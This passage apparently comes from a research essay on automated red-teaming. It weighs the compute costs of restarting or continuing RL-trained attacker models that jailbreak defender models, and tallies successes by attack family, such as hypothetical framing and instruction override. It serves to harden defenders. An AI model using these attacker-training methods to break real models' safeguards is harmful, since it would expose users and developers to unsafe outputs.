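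The GFlowNet attackers in Active Attacks avoid the all-or-nothing problem in another way. Their loss compares each prompt's probability with its own reward, so even a batch of failures changes the weights, although the attacker still can't learn from failures alone which attacks would work.

### What the extra 6% in Active Attacks pays for

Yun and colleagues describe Active Attacks as using about 6% more compute than ordinary training. Their table lists 22 hours and 34 minutes for training the attacker, plus 1 hour and 18 minutes (5.76%) for retraining the defender. The extra time comes from patching the defender, not from restarting the attacker, so a run in which the attacker kept its weights and faced the same four patches would need it too.

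The reset itself takes almost no time, but the attacker finds little during any steps it then spends getting back to a useful success rate. Those steps come out of the 22 hours and 34 minutes. The five attackers split the 5,000 steps that the plain GFlowNet attacker has to itself, so each gets only about four and a half hours.

Yun and colleagues don't report how many steps that takes. If it takes 200, four restarts would use 800 steps, or 16% of the attacker training. That would be about 3 hours and 36 minutes, nearly three times as long as all the patching, and none of it would appear in the table as extra compute.

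The paper's comparisons already account for this time, because every reinforcement-learning method had the same number of reward queries. But they didn't include a continued attacker, so they don't show whether one would have found more in the same 5,000 steps.

Patching also took little compute partly because the defender was small, with 1.5 billion parameters. Each retraining took about 20 minutes, the same as 72 attacker steps. Retraining and re-evaluating a large commercial model would take much more compute per patch. Each round would then take more compute whether the attacker continues or restarts, and relearning would be a smaller share of the total.

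### A break-even case

Suppose a continued attacker finds $a$ new attacks per step after a patch, and a restarted one finds nothing for $w$ steps and then $b$ per step. In $T$ steps the continued attacker finds $aT$ new attacks. The restarted attacker needs $w + aT/b$ steps to find as many, so it is cheaper if

$$w < T\left(1 - \frac{a}{b}\right)$$

With 1,000 steps per round, as in Active Attacks, this gives the following limits.

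| How much faster the restarted attacker finds new attacks ($b/a$) | Steps it can waste |
|---|---|
| Same speed | 0 |
| 1.25 times | 200 |
| Twice | 500 |
| 5 times | 800 |
| 10 times | 900 |

The length of the round matters as much as the speed. Tava's rounds have only two attacker updates. In two of his first three runs, it took about eight updates before 35–42% of first attempts worked on the original defender, and in the third it took about sixteen to reach 38%. If a restarted attacker needed that long to catch up before its usual two updates, and the developers waited for it, each round would need 10 to 18 updates, or five to nine times the attacker compute. It would probably need even more against a hardened defender. If the developers didn't wait, every round would use an attacker that had barely started to learn. Restarting is therefore practical only if rounds are long or if it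 happens only once every several rounds.

The formula also depends on what counts as a new attack. Tava's attackers moved towards hypothetical framing, and the other families' shares of the successes mostly fell, but the numbers of successes followed a different pattern. The table converts his shares into approximate counts, pooled over three runs, with 13,824 attacks in each column.

| Family | Successes in first three updates | Successes in last three updates |
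|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical framing | 78 | 3,550 |
| Format transformation | 288 | 880 |
| Instruction override | 91 | 430 |
| Contextual manipulation | 56 | 620 |
| Role play | 21 | 120 |

Format transformation lost most of its share, yet the late attackers produced three times as many working examples of it. For the same number of attacks, the experienced attacker had more successes in all five families. The fresh attacker's only advantage would be in differences that these labels don't capture, such as variety within a family. That variety did fall, so the advantage may be real, but the counts make restarting hard to justify on compute grounds.

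However, the defender can't use most of these successes, because Tava trains it on at most 64 per round and even the early attackers produced about 60 per batch, or 120 per round. Successes beyond 64 only help if someone selects from them. Choosing the 64 evenly across families would take almost no compute and might recover some of the variety that a restart is supposed to provide.

### What a pool adds

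Saved models take up little space if they are adapters. An adapter of the rank that Tava uses, attached to every linear layer of his 14-billion-parameter attacker, would take about 140 megabytes, compared with nearly 30 gigabytes for the full model. The adapters for twelve old attackers would fit in under two gigabytes and could share one copy of the base model. If the developers retrain all of the defender's weights rather than train an adapter, they have to save a full-sized model for each old defender.

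Training against old defenders doesn't have to take more compute either. An attack on a saved defender needs one answer and one verdict, just like an attack on the newest one. But the attacker gets less practice against the current defender.

Compute use grows in testing, because $m$ attackers and $n$ defenders make $mn$ pairings. Counting the untrained models, twelve rounds give 13 attackers and 13 defenders, or 169 pairings. Tava's regular test uses 208 attacks, so running it on every pairing would take 35,152 answers and verdicts, almost as many as the 36,864 in a whole training run. The attackers would need to write only 2,704 attacks, because the developers can send each attacker's 208 prompts to every defender. Multi-turn attacks can't be reused this way, because each message depends on the defender's last answer.

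The next round would add 27 pairings, and the one after that 29. Developers can stop the growth by keeping a fixed number of old models, or by running the full set of tests only every few rounds, but they may then leave out the model that would have revealed a relapse.

### Starting from a general-purpose attacker

Another way to reduce the compute needed for restarts is to train one good attacker in advance and return to it each time. Bullwinkel and colleagues begin their co-training from such a checkpoint, which took 200 steps of attacker training. Reusing a checkpoint like this for twelve restarts would make up for those 200 steps if it saved about 17 steps per restart.

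Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to attack for whatever goal its instructions describe. A much larger model first writes specific examples of the goal and suggests ways to disguise the request, and the attacker works from those. On goals that it trained on, its success rose from 33.89% to 85%. On goals that it had never seen, it rose from 20.87% to 29.35%, or to 37.8% for the best version trained against Qwen3-8B. (The two sets used different scoring methods, so part of the gap between them may come from the scoring.)

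The untrained figures may be more important. An attacker that succeeds 21% of the time on every goal would already have about 98% useful groups, and at 29% it would have more than 99%. If the goals were equally difficult, the detailed instructions had removed most of the cold start before training. Tava's attacker received no strategy and began with very few successes. The defenders and judges differ too much to attribute the whole difference to the instructions, but improving the instructions takes far less compute than a new training run and should come first.

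A general attacker still has some of the old problems. Padmakumar and colleagues found that success on the trained goals was highest after three passes through the training data, but success on some unseen goals peaked earlier, and they suspect overfitting after the first pass. The untrained model's successful attacks were also slightly more diverse on average than those of the best trained models. The best checkpoint to restart from is therefore probably earlier than the one with the highest training score.

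The defender that the starting model trained against also matters. Limbach and colleagues tested two attackers on GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model behind a content filter. The one trained against the weaker Qwen2.5-32B succeeded on 92.5% of behaviours, and the one trained on GLM itself on 85%. They suggest that the attacker earned rewards more often when training against the weaker model. The difference is only three of the 40 test behaviours, but the transferred attacker did no worse and needed no training on the expensive target. Transfer worked poorly when the two defenders differed greatly in robustness, so an attacker trained on the original, unpatched defender may be a poor starting point after ten rounds of patches. A recent saved defender would be a closer match to the current one, but the continued attacker is the one that has trained on recent defenders.

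For defender training, Padmakumar and colleagues propose keeping the general attacker fixed and updating only the target. That would eliminate the compute used for attacker training, but the defender might learn to refuse only the kinds of attack that one attacker tends to produce. They have not tried it, and neither they nor Limbach and colleagues restarted their attacker against a defender patched with that attacker's attacks. Developers can check their own case with little compute by sending the newly patched defender one batch of 1,536 attacks from each candidate starting model. This would show how many groups are useful and which kinds of attack still work. Each batch is about a twenty-fourth of the attacks in one of Tava's runs.
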